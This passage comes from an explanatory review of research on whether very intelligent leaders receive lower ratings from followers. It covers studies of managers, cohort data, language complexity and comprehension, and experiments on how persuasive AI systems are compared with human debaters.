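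As partial support, the authors cite a 2015 study by Wai and Rindermann, which found that people in the top 1% of intelligence are heavily overrepresented among Fortune 500 chief executives. This shows that very high intelligence does not keep people from becoming chief executives. But the study did not measure how colleagues rate them once they have the job, and many may have been appointed for their education or past results.

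It also bears on a dilemma raised in the University of Lausanne's summary. Companies that promote middle managers partly on colleagues' ratings may hold back the people who would do best in senior posts. The chief executives' intelligence suggests that this doesn't happen often enough to keep very intelligent people out of those posts, perhaps because the penalty in ratings is small compared with the other factors in a promotion.

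Antonakis told EHS Today that he would like to study both very high-ranking and lower-level leaders. Perceived effectiveness should peak at a lower level of intelligence for supervisors of less intelligent groups than for the middle managers. Comparing leaders at several ranks, and testing their subordinates too, would show whether the peak moves with the group's intelligence, which a single sample with an assumed group average cannot show.

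## Large samples and later tests for a downturn

Only about ten managers in the 2017 study scored above an IQ of 130, too few to show reliably what happens at high intelligence. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) had data on far more such people. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, they used four long-running studies with 48,558 participants to test the common belief that intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, beyond an IQ of 100 or 120. They found no downside to high ability, but they looked at outcomes such as income and health, not at how people rate their leaders.

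### Four cohorts and almost no curves

All four studies measured ability in youth and followed the participants into adult life.

| Cohort | Participants | Number at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Longitudinal Study | Wisconsin high school graduates of 1957 | 10,317 |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 | Americans born 1957–64 | 12,686 |
| British Cohort Study | People born in Britain in one week of 1970 | 16,571 |
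| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 | Americans born 1980–84 | 8,984 |

These numbers add up to 48,558, so the total counts everyone who enrolled. Results for later life rest on fewer people because some participants drop out. Even so, if the cohorts resemble the general population, about 1,100 of the original members had IQs above 130 and about 65 had IQs above 145.

Higher ability in youth went with better results on most occupational, educational, health and social outcomes. Depending on the outcome, ability explained on average between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only another 0.1% on average, compared with 3.4% in the study of managers. Nearly all the curves were either this small or did not reappear in another cohort or a later survey.

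A bend of this size hardly matters. If an outcome improves by 0.3 SDs for each SD of ability, a squared term that explains 0.1% of the variation has a coefficient of about −0.022, which puts the peak 6.7 SDs above the average, at an IQ of 200. If the outcome improves by only 0.05 SDs per SD of ability, the peak is at an IQ of about 117, but the outcome for someone with an IQ of 145 would still be only 0.08 SDs below its peak.

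The bibliography of the US surveys lists the paper by Brown and colleagues under income, educational attainment, health, body mass index, depression, well-being and sociability. None of these is a measure of leadership or a rating by colleagues, though sociability comes closest.

Most other large studies also found no peak. *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing*, from 2024, found that curves fitted the relationship between intelligence and well-being no better than straight lines. Its genetic analysis did suggest that intelligence lowers well-being, so intelligence may do harm even without a peak. There is at least one inverted U. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, a study of adult finances, found that people of average ability had the most debt. This is hardly a penalty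 for high intelligence, since most people would prefer less debt.

Marginal Revolution's *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023) describes a study of 59,000 Swedish men who took a compulsory conscription test. Ability rose with wages but levelled off among the highest earners. The study measured how intelligent people at each income are, not how much people at each level of intelligence earn, so it doesn't show that income stops rising with ability. If the very highest salaries depend largely on luck or family background, top earners will be no more intelligent than the people just below them, even if every IQ point raises expected income.

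### A bend is not yet a downturn

The managers' curve has a significant squared term, but this shows only that the relationship bends. Suppose that ratings rise quickly up to an IQ of 110 and very slowly after that, without ever falling:

| IQ | Actual rating | Best-fitting parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.87 |
| 110 | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| 120 | 3.60 | 3.70 |
| 130 | 3.65 | 3.77 |
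| 140 | 3.70 | 3.61 |

The parabola explains 97% of the variation in these invented ratings, and its squared term is significant at the 5% level even with only six data points. But it peaks at an IQ of about 128 and wrongly predicts a lower rating at 140 than at 120, because the ratings rise steeply at the low end.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, showed by simulation that, under realistic conditions, a quadratic regression can find a U shape every time in data that follow a logarithmic curve, which flattens but never stops rising. In other cases, it misses a real U shape however large the sample.

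His alternative, published in 2018 as *Two Lines*, fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. The relationship is an inverted U only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. In the example, the line through the three lowest IQs rises by 0.75 rating points per 10 IQ points, and the line through the three highest rises by 0.05. Both slopes are positive, so the test finds no downturn.

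Deciding where the low values end is the difficult part. Simonsohn and a colleague had first proposed splitting the data at the parabola's peak, but this was the least powerful method in his simulations. He now uses his "Robin Hood" procedure, which moves the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. The two lines don't have to meet, because each estimates only the average slope in its own range. A reader found that the test gave false alarms about 20% of the time when the data were noisier in one range than in the other, and Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise.

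Antonakis and colleagues checked the slope beyond the managers' peak, but they calculated it from the fitted parabola. Simonsohn rejects such checks too, because they are valid only if the true relationship is a parabola. The two-lines test would avoid that assumption, but it would have little power with only about 38 managers above the peak. It would detect a real downturn of the estimated size about one time in three, by a rough calculation from the published coefficients.

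### How promotion can create a false penalty

Even if the most intelligent managers do get lower ratings, their intelligence may not be the cause. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a general problem called Berkson's paradox. For example, if either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put someone in hospital, patients who have one disease are less likely to have the other.

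Companies may create the same pattern when they choose managers. For example, a firm might have 300 employees, 100 each with IQs of 100, 120 and 140. Half of the employees at each IQ level have good social skills. As a manager, someone with an IQ of 100 and poor social skills would get a rating of 3.0 out of 5. Every 20 extra IQ points add 0.2, and good social skills add 0.8. The firm promotes everyone with good social skills. It also promotes everyone with an IQ of 140 because it needs their technical ability.

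| IQ | Average rating if everyone were a manager | Actual managers | Their average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 50, all with good social skills | 3.8 |
| 120 | 3.6 | 50, all with good social skills | 4.0 |
| 140 | 3.8 | 100, half with good social skills | 3.8 |

Among the actual managers, ratings peak at an IQ of 120, even though higher intelligence improves everyone's rating. The two-lines test can't detect this error, because managers with an IQ of 140 really do have lower ratings than those with an IQ of 120. Comparing managers with the same social skills would reveal it, but the 2017 study had only the managers' own descriptions of their personalities.

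Not every promotion rule produces an inverted U, however. Suppose intelligence and social skill are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, and a firm promotes everyone whose scores on the two, in SDs above average, add up to at least 2. Managers of average intelligence would then have social skills averaging 2.4 SDs above the mean, compared with 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3 for managers 1, 2 and 3 SDs above average in intelligence. Social skill falls fastest at the lower end of this intelligence range, so the rule would bend the ratings into a U, the opposite of what the 2017 study found. Selection can explain the managers' curve only if companies make exceptions for their most intelligent employees, as in the table, or do something with a similar effect.

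Real groups show signs of selection. In *Quants and poets*, Wallen, Brown and Morris (2026) studied 698 students at an elite American business school. The students' verbal and quantitative scores on the admissions test correlated at −.12, although the two abilities are positively correlated in the general population. A likely reason is that the school accepts a weaker score on one part from applicants who do very well on the other.

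### Leaders chosen by lottery

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing leaders at random. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) did this in about half of the sessions in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, a study of 555 people, most of them graduate students. In the other sessions, the people who most wanted to manage got the job. Each of the 186 managers led several different pairs of workers, usually four, for about 15 minutes per pair. The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's score was its lowest result on the three types, so the manager had to notice which type was falling behind and reassign people.

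The researchers adjusted each team's score for how well its members solved such problems alone, which left a measure of the manager's contribution. This measure correlated with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) at .22 among the 90 lottery managers and .25 among all 186 managers. A test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes did not predict how well the lottery managers did.

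Weidmann and colleagues also tested store managers at a South American grocery chain. Among the 94 in the analysis, those who scored one SD higher in fluid intelligence contributed 0.03 SDs less to sales, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results fit what one would expect from selection, with intelligence helping managers picked at random but appearing useless among those a company has already promoted. But running a shop is very different from directing two people for 15 minutes, and both estimates are so imprecise that the true relationship could be the same in both settings.

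A second experiment used puzzles that depended more on conversation. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) randomly assigned each of 249 leaders to several teams of three followers. Each member held different clues to a puzzle, such as what was wrong with a machine, and the leader had to question the others and then decide on an answer. Fluid intelligence was among the strongest predictors of the teams' results, so intelligent leaders evidently had no general difficulty communicating with their teams. However, the followers only had to understand the leader's questions, because the leader made the final decision and didn't need to convince anyone.

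Both experiments measured how well teams performed, not what team members thought of their leaders. The results are also linear correlations, which could hide a decline among the few most intelligent leaders.

### No direct replication

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 study by testing a new sample of leaders, collecting ratings from their colleagues and checking for a curve. No later study seems to have measured the followers' intelligence as well, which Simonton's theory requires, and no meta-analysis of leadership ratings seems to have tested for a downturn. The evidence for the downturn among managers therefore still comes from 171 people.

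Among the newer work, the business school study comes closest, since it includes both test scores and ratings by classmates. Students with higher quantitative scores held slightly fewer offices in student clubs (a correlation of −.08), and classmates found them about as assertive and inclusive as other students. Classmates found those with higher verbal scores more assertive (.17) but less inclusive (−.11). Wallen and colleagues also cite an earlier study at a competitive business school, where students with higher total scores got better grades but held fewer leadership positions and made a worse impression on their peers.

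These results don't fit Simonton's theory very well, although they look like a penalty for intelligence. His theory puts the peak 1.2 SDs above the average of the group, which here consists of other highly selected students. Most of the class would be below the peak, so the overall correlation between intelligence and leadership should be positive. Selection explains the results at least as well as a penalty does, because applicants with modest scores probably needed other strengths, such as experience leading people, to get in.

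If the 2017 estimates are right, a replication using a two-lines test would need more than 600 similar managers to have a good chance of confirming the downturn. A smaller sample could be enough if it were selected to include many leaders with very high intelligence scores.

### Life outcomes and ratings

The cohort results and the managers' curve can both be right. Income and health depend on many things besides colleagues' approval, so a penalty in ratings could exist without showing up in a cohort. According to the 2017 estimates, a manager with an IQ of 140 is rated 0.56 SDs lower than one with an IQ of 120. Suppose a drop of one SD in ratings lowers a manager's income by 0.1 SDs, and one in five people with an IQ of 140 is a manager. The penalty would then lower the average income of all people with that IQ by about 0.01 SDs, far too little to outweigh the benefits of intelligence.

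People also tend to work with others of similar ability. An engineer with an IQ of 135 whose colleagues average 120 is only one SD above them, slightly below the peak in Simonton's theory, while someone with an IQ of 125 whose colleagues average 100 is past the peak. So even if every workplace penalised people who were too far ahead of their colleagues, a cohort study that recorded only each person's own IQ might still find that a higher IQ is always better.

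The cohorts are much stronger evidence against broader claims, such as Gladwell's threshold of 120 for advantages in life in general and Hollingworth's "optimum intelligence" for happiness and adjustment. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* tested claims of this kind directly and found neither a threshold nor a decline. The straight-line relationship for US presidents does concern leaders, but historians rated those presidents largely on results.

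## Evidence on the communication gap and rival explanations

The usual explanation for the downturn requires three claims to be true: more intelligent leaders speak in more complex ways, followers understand them less well, and followers rate them lower for that reason. If very intelligent leaders speak as plainly as other people, or if followers understand them fully and still disapprove, the managers' lower ratings must have another cause.

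The 2017 study of managers tested none of these claims. The available evidence comes from student essays, science writing and political speeches, and hardly any of it includes intelligence tests.

### Do more intelligent people use more complex language?

More intelligent people seem to use longer words in writing. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) cites a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King in which students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, used more long words in class assignments.

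But people also choose long words to impress. When Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He also cites evidence that people use more big words when they feel insecure. Complex wording is therefore an unreliable sign of high intelligence.

A speaker's job also affects how easy they are to follow. The University of Copenhagen's *When politicians gain power, their language becomes garbled* (2025) reports on political scientist Frederik Hjorth's analysis of almost 1.5 million snippets of Danish parliamentary speeches from three decades. Politicians spoke less simply when their party entered government and returned to simpler language when it left, though their intelligence presumably stayed the same. Hjorth thinks the role forces ministers to speak this way, since they have to present bills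 and discuss technical subjects such as regulation. Similarly, if companies give their most intelligent managers the most technical work, these managers could be harder to follow even if they explain things as well as anyone could.

US presidents also adapt their speech. Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically* draws on a 1981 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which presidents spoke more simply while campaigning than after they had won. Tetlock measured integrative complexity, the degree to which a statement recognises several points of view and connects them. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than 30 years of research on integrative complexity, treats it as a state that depends on the situation rather than a stable trait.

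Conway and Zubrod (2021), in *Evaluating the Integrative Complexity of Joe Biden and Donald Trump*, found that both men spoke unusually simply for presidents, partly because the complexity of presidents' speech has been declining since 1960. Changing habits of political speech are a more likely reason for the decline than a steady fall in presidents' intelligence.

High intelligence evidently enables complex speech but doesn't require it. Candidates also seem to speak most simply when asking for votes, which makes it harder to blame brilliant presidents' narrow victories on voters not understanding them.

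### Do followers understand less?

Complex wording makes a message harder to understand. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared scientists' own lay summaries of their articles in the journal *PNAS* with simpler summaries written by the language model GPT-4. People understood the research better after reading the simpler summaries, and they described it more concretely in their own words.

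Studies of political messages give similar results. *Can Simple Language Affect Voters' Political Knowledge and Their Beliefs About Politicians?* (Bischof and Senninger, 2025) found in survey experiments in Germany that simpler statements increased political knowledge. *The Effects of Sophisticated Political Communication*, a conference paper by the same researchers, describes a pre-test in which messages with the same content differed only in sentence length, word length and word familiarity. People remembered less of the complex versions.

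However, two experiments in *How informative and persuasive is simple elite communication?* (2019) found that citizens learned less from simple political rhetoric than from complex rhetoric, regardless of the issue or the speaker's party. This may be because simple messages often contain less information. For example, "We will shorten hospital queues" is easier to follow than an explanation of how, but it tells listeners very little about the policy.

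These experiments compare texts, not people, so they can't show how large a gap in intelligence a listener can cope with. Nobody appears to have tested whether comprehension between adults fails at a gap of 1 SD, as Simonton assumed, or at any other gap. To do so, researchers would have to measure the intelligence of speakers and listeners, ask each speaker to explain the same unfamiliar material, and check how much each listener understood.

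If Simonton is right, listeners should understand most of what a speaker says up to an intelligence gap of about 1 SD, and much less beyond it. Comprehension might instead depend only on the listener's intelligence and how difficult the material is. Less intelligent listeners would then understand less of what any speaker says, and a brilliant leader would be no harder to follow than a moderately intelligent one giving the same message.

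### The curse of knowledge

Even leaders who want to be clear may misjudge what others can follow. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber called this the curse of knowledge. They asked people who already knew certain companies' earnings to guess what less informed people had predicted. The guesses were too close to the real earnings because the informed participants could not ignore what they knew. Trading in an experimental market, where such errors cost money, reduced the bias by about half.

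The best-known demonstration is from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. She asked people to tap the rhythm of famous songs on a table and estimate how often a listener would recognise the song. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, expected about 50%. The listeners heard only knocking and named just 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%.

People cannot easily set such knowledge aside even when recalling their own earlier judgements. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a study in which participants estimated the likelihood of various results of Richard Nixon's coming visit to the USSR, such as an agreement on a joint space programme. After learning what had happened, they remembered their estimates as closer to the actual outcome than they had been.

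The effect is sometimes much smaller. In an experiment Birch and Bloom published in 2007, participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister moves it to another box and rearranges the boxes so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants who knew the violin was in the red box gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first, compared with 23% among those who didn't know which box it was in.

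Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated this seven times with about 3,000 people in total. The combined effect was 0.20 SDs, less than half of the original 0.47. In the largest experiment, the two estimates were 22% and 17%. They concluded that the effect might be too small to matter much in everyday life. That seems right for tasks like this one, where people only have to remember that Vicki was out of the room. Explaining a strategy to someone who lacks the background is probably closer to tapping a song.

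The curse of knowledge supports the communication-gap explanation only indirectly, because it concerns differences in knowledge, not intelligence. Newton's tappers and listeners could have swapped roles and made the same mistakes. A manager of average intelligence who has worked on a project for two years may therefore be as hard for a newcomer to follow as a brilliant one. More intelligent people tend to know more, which could make them worse at judging what others need to hear, but they may also be better at correcting for that bias. None of these experiments compared people of different intelligence.

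Feedback can help narrow the communication gap. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, people with private information judged whether the recipient of a message would notice that it was sarcastic, and feedback made them better at taking the recipient's perspective. Managers who regularly ask their staff what they have understood should therefore be easier to follow than those who only send memos.

### Do readers penalise authors who are hard to follow?

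Oppenheimer's 2006 paper is the best-known evidence that they do. He ran five experiments in which Stanford students read a short text and judged its author. In the first, he took application essays for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. In the other experiments they rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

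| What made the text harder to read | Students | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in an application essay | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes, with his name given | 39 (both Descartes rows) | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translation, author anonymous | – | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| The long words of a sociology abstract, compared with shorter synonyms | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
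| An awkward italic font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

An essay with only every third eligible word replaced scored in between, at −0.17. In the sociology abstract, the same kind of automatic replacement improved ratings when the new words were shorter. This addresses the objection to the first experiment that automatic replacement produces clumsy prose.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports all the main differences as significant at the 5% level, but the usual two-sided tests give p-values of about .09 for the three versions of the essay, .06 for Descartes, .05 for the abstract and .10 for the font. The trend across the three essay versions has a p-value of .04. Four results in the same direction are more convincing than any one alone, but a run of borderline results would also appear if weaker experiments had gone unpublished.

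There appears to be no direct replication. *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal* (Alter and Oppenheimer, 2008) reported a related effect of how easily people can process words, but the one recorded attempt to replicate it failed.

The toner experiment, where the effect reversed, is the most interesting for leadership. Oppenheimer explains the reversal by proposing that readers could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to blame the author, and overcorrected. If he is right, staff who think a subject is inherently difficult may not blame a leader for being hard to follow, and may even give that leader extra credit.

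Reputation also mattered more than wording. Readers who knew that the author was Descartes rated him 1.6 to 1.8 points higher than readers of the same translation who did not, while the complex translation lowered his rating by less than a point. People would presumably tolerate obscurity for longer from an established leader than from a new one.

Oppenheimer tested needless complexity. He warned that readers may think better of an author for using a long word when it is the most precise one available, and that speech might work differently from writing. His readers were able students who could probably work out what the long words meant. They rated authors lower because the text took effort to read, so his results don't show what happens when listeners can't understand at all.

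Markowitz's second experiment partly contradicts him. 274 Americans each read three summaries, some by scientists and some by GPT-4, and judged the authors. They rated a simpler summary's author as more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. Perhaps technical terms in a scientific summary look like expertise, whereas long words in an application essay look like showing off. GPT-4's summaries may also have differed from the scientists' in ways other than simplicity.

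Other research supports his claim about credibility. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* describes an "easiness effect" in several earlier studies, in which non-experts find easier texts more credible, feel more confident about deciding for themselves, and feel less need to consult an expert. This reduced need for an expert could be a problem for leaders, because staff who find everything easy to follow may think they could manage without the leader who explains it.

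A penalty for complex language would produce an inverted U only if, at high intelligence, it grew faster than the benefit of better decisions, as it does in Simonton's models. If each additional IQ point raised ratings by one fixed amount through better decisions and lowered them by another through harder language, the relationship would still be a straight line. None of these experiments tested whether the penalty grows faster than the benefit.

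### Does simpler speech win votes?

Voters resemble followers more than essay readers do, but the results on political speech conflict. In Hjorth's experiment with more than 4,000 participants, people rated politicians more favourably when the politicians made the same points in simple language. In *Let's talk populist?*, Kittel asked 3,325 Germans in the winter of 2020–21 to choose between pairs of candidate statements, and simple language nearly always made them less likely to choose the candidate who used it.

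The two experiments differed in country, statements and task, so it is hard to say which is the better guide. People may like a plain speaker when they rate one politician, but look for signs of competence when they choose between two. The effect may also depend on the audience. In the 2019 experiments, simple rhetoric persuaded audiences who already agreed with the politician but made no difference to polarised ones.

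Education may also matter. Vanderbilt University's *Presidential oratory trumps ideology for some voters, says VU political scientist* (2008) describes research by Christian Grose and Jason Husser, who compared the complexity of candidates' language in presidential debates with how people voted between 1976 and 2004. Most voters preferred more complex speakers, and the effect was strongest among the most educated. This looks a little like Simonton's stratification model, in which the best level of intelligence for a leader rises with the group's. But the finding rests on only eight elections, with about sixteen major-party candidacies that also differed in many ways besides language.

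Studies of populist politicians also cast doubt on the idea that plain words win votes. *The Language of Right-Wing Populist Leaders* (McDonnell and Ondelli, 2022) compared Donald Trump, Marine Le Pen, Nigel Farage and Matteo Salvini with their mainstream rivals and found that the populists' language was not significantly simpler on average. Trump's was only slightly simpler than Hillary Clinton's. *Simply Speaking?* (Kittel, 2025) found that right-wing populists used the most complex language in the German parliament.

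Researchers define complexity differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Grose and Husser used a readability formula based on features such as syllable counts, whereas Conway, Gornick and colleagues (2012), in *Does Complex or Simple Rhetoric Win Elections?*, analysed the integrative complexity of US presidential campaigns. A sentence can be very easy to read and still weigh two sides of a question, as in "This tax cut would help the shops, but it would also close the library." If voters disliked such sentences, the reason would have to be something other than difficulty understanding them, such as a preference for leaders who sound certain.

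Overall, this research doesn't support the claim that voters generally punish complex speech. It also can't show whether they punish intelligence, because a politician of any ability can hire a speechwriter.

### Explanations that don't involve understanding

Followers might give a very intelligent leader low ratings even if they understand everything the leader says. At least four other explanations are possible, and each predicts something that the communication-gap explanation doesn't.

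| Possible reason for low ratings | What would distinguish it from a failure to understand |
|---|---|
| The leader is unlike the group | Members who understand the leader fully still give low ratings, especially if they identify strongly with the group |
| The leader seems cold or aloof | Very intelligent leaders who seem warm get good ratings even from people who don't understand them |
| The leader threatens colleagues' standing | The lowest ratings come from ambitious colleagues just below the leader in ability |
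| The leader wants different things | Followers can describe the leader's plan correctly and still reject it |

The first reason comes from the social psychologist Michael Hogg, who argued that people who identify with a group prefer leaders who are typical, or "prototypical", of it. Antonakis and colleagues treat this as compatible with the comprehension explanation, because in their account people see a leader as less prototypical when they can't understand the leader's message. But a leader could also seem unlike the group for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as an upper-class accent or a love of opera.

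The two explanations are hard to separate because complex language has both effects, and either could lower a politician's ratings. In the pre-test by Bischof and Senninger, people remembered less of the complex messages and also drew conclusions about the politician's class and education.

Both explanations also predict that the best level of intelligence depends on the group. Antonakis and colleagues give the example of Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, who could still lead if he found followers clever enough to appreciate his prose. Such followers would both understand him better and be more like him. The same is true of J., the boy in Hollingworth's study who became a leader after moving to a class of very intelligent children.

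A better test would give everybody the same simple message and vary only what they know about the speaker. If people rate the speaker lower when told that the speaker's IQ is 150, the cause can't be that they didn't understand the message. Researchers could also ask followers how intelligent they think their leader is, which the 2017 study didn't measure. Oppenheimer's results suggest that a leader who is needlessly hard to follow will seem less intelligent, whereas one who is "too cerebral" should seem very intelligent and be unpopular for it.

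As for aloofness, agreeable managers in that study got much better ratings, so warmth matters. *Predicting the Primaries Through the Candidates' Debate Language* (2019), a UT Austin News op-ed by Kayla Jordan and James Pennebaker, compares the winners of eight US presidential primaries with their opponents. Seven winners sounded more optimistic, six used less of the language typical of high-status people, and five sounded more authentic, meaning they spoke more openly and personally.

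With eight contests, six or more matches would happen by chance about one time in seven, and five or more about one time in three. Only the result for optimism is hard to attribute to luck. Jordan and Pennebaker also used this pattern to look ahead to 2020. They named Amy Klobuchar and Julian Castro as candidates to watch and wondered whether Joe Biden would lose the general election if nominated. Biden won both the nomination and the election. Their measures also don't show whether intelligent candidates sound colder.

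The most distinctive prediction comes from the idea that intelligent leaders threaten colleagues' standing. The lowest ratings should then come from people close to the leader in intelligence, who understand the leader best and compete for the same promotions, rather than from those furthest below, as we would expect if people rate leaders poorly because they can't understand them. No study of leaders seems to have compared the two groups. The comparison may not be possible with the managers' existing ratings, because the raters were anonymous and the researchers recorded no identifiers.

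Challenges from rivals can't explain why ratings fall for the most intelligent leaders. These leaders have the fewest critics who can outdo them, so Simonton's criticism factor only helps explain why ratings rise at first. Rivals could cause the later fall only if they attacked leaders for being brilliant, which would again be a reaction to a threat.

Different goals could lower a leader's ratings even in a friendly group with no communication problems. Hollingworth's six-year-old and his playmates wanted different games, and explaining his in simpler words would hardly have helped. A chief engineer might want to spend three years rebuilding a system that the staff would rather patch. If low ratings come from such disagreements, clearer communication could lower them further, because the staff would find out sooner what the engineer planned.

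### Could very intelligent leaders simplify?

The strongest objection to the communication-gap explanation is that a very intelligent person should be able to speak simply. Simonton replies that simplifying seems condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others.

Ordinary audiences show little sign of feeling talked down to. Hjorth's participants preferred politicians who spoke simply, and Markowitz's readers trusted writers more when their summaries were simple. Kittel's experiment is the main exception, but its results don't show whether simple statements put voters off because they seemed condescending or because they seemed incompetent.

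These experiments don't quite test the reply fairly, however. A message seems condescending only if listeners realise that the speaker has simplified it for their benefit, but the participants saw only one version, from someone they didn't know. Employees who have heard their manager talk to the engineers would notice the difference. Researchers could test this by first letting listeners hear how the speaker addresses experts.

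Evidence is mixed on whether people who use simple language seem unsophisticated. Markowitz's readers thought the simpler authors less intelligent, and the most educated voters in Grose and Husser's study were the most attracted to complex speech. But Oppenheimer's students, who were also highly educated, thought simpler authors more intelligent. He suggested that experts might react differently from students, because a text without jargon can make its author look like an outsider to the field. So a leader who simplifies may lose some standing with specialists, but probably not with everyone.

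Some leaders may also be worse at simplifying than the objection assumes. *PNAS* asks its authors for a lay summary, so they have no reason to fear that plain language will seem condescending. Markowitz compared 34,584 of these summaries with the technical abstracts of the same articles. On a readability scale where 100 is very easy, the abstracts averaged 12.5 and the lay summaries 13.0. For a random sample of 800 articles, GPT-4 wrote summaries following the journal's instructions. Its summaries scored 17.6, and the scientists' scored 12.9.

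The scientists may not have tried very hard to write simply, but the curse of knowledge would produce the same result by making them think their writing was already simple. This answers the objection better than Simonton does, though it applies to experts of any intelligence. Presidents and Danish politicians do change how simply they speak, but they have speechwriters and years of practice in front of audiences.

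Some messages also lose their value when a speaker simplifies them. Hjorth's ministers used difficult language partly because they had to be precise about the law. A manager can tell staff in one sentence that their factory will close, but those who want to know why the company chose theirs will need a more complicated explanation.

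## How people respond to more capable AI systems

Researchers can put a weaker or a stronger AI model into the same conversation and measure what people believe, understand and approve of afterwards. This comes close to making a manager more intelligent and seeing how the ratings change, which they can't do. If very intelligent speakers lose influence because others can't follow them, stronger models should eventually become less persuasive, harder to follow or less acceptable.

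So far, AI systems have become more persuasive as they have become more capable, and the experiments show no clear peak. In one study, a model's solutions became harder to follow as its answers improved, but probably because of what the researchers rewarded rather than how intelligent the model was. Whether people accept an AI's involvement depends a good deal on the AI's goal.

### AI against champion debaters

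Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and could not match professional debaters when tested against them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested whether newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could do better, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, people who talked to a persuasive AI moved about 13 points towards its side. The human persuaders achieved less:

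| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Coaching didn't help them much, even though they talked to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written in their place. The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, and the other leads come from all three experiments together.

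The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

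This limits what we can conclude about intelligence from the result. When the AI could write no more than a human expert, it did only as well as the expert. Its advantage without that limit therefore probably came from presenting a larger number of ordinary arguments in the same 15 minutes, rather than arguments too advanced for people to invent or follow.

Participants gave no sign of minding long messages full of facts, though such messages should still strain comprehension. They rated the unrestricted AI about 12 points higher than the restricted one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also felt better understood by it and enjoyed the conversation more. It seemed less human to them, by 7.5 points, but persuaded them more, which suggests that people don't follow only speakers who seem like themselves.

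The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Simonton's theory would not predict this, because people who know little about an issue should have the most trouble following a rapid series of facts. However, knowledge is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, and the researchers did not test how much of the conversation participants understood.

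The participants evidently could not check what they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. They may have found the AI easy to follow without being able to judge whether it was right.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, whereas Antonakis and colleagues expect cerebral detachment from very intelligent leaders.

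Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The experiments used short conversations between strangers, so they did not test whether a persuader could keep people's support through setbacks and decisions that require sacrifice, as a leader must.

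### Larger models and better-trained models

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined how persuasiveness changes as language models improve. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK, and compared the models by the computing power used in their initial training, a rough measure of general ability.

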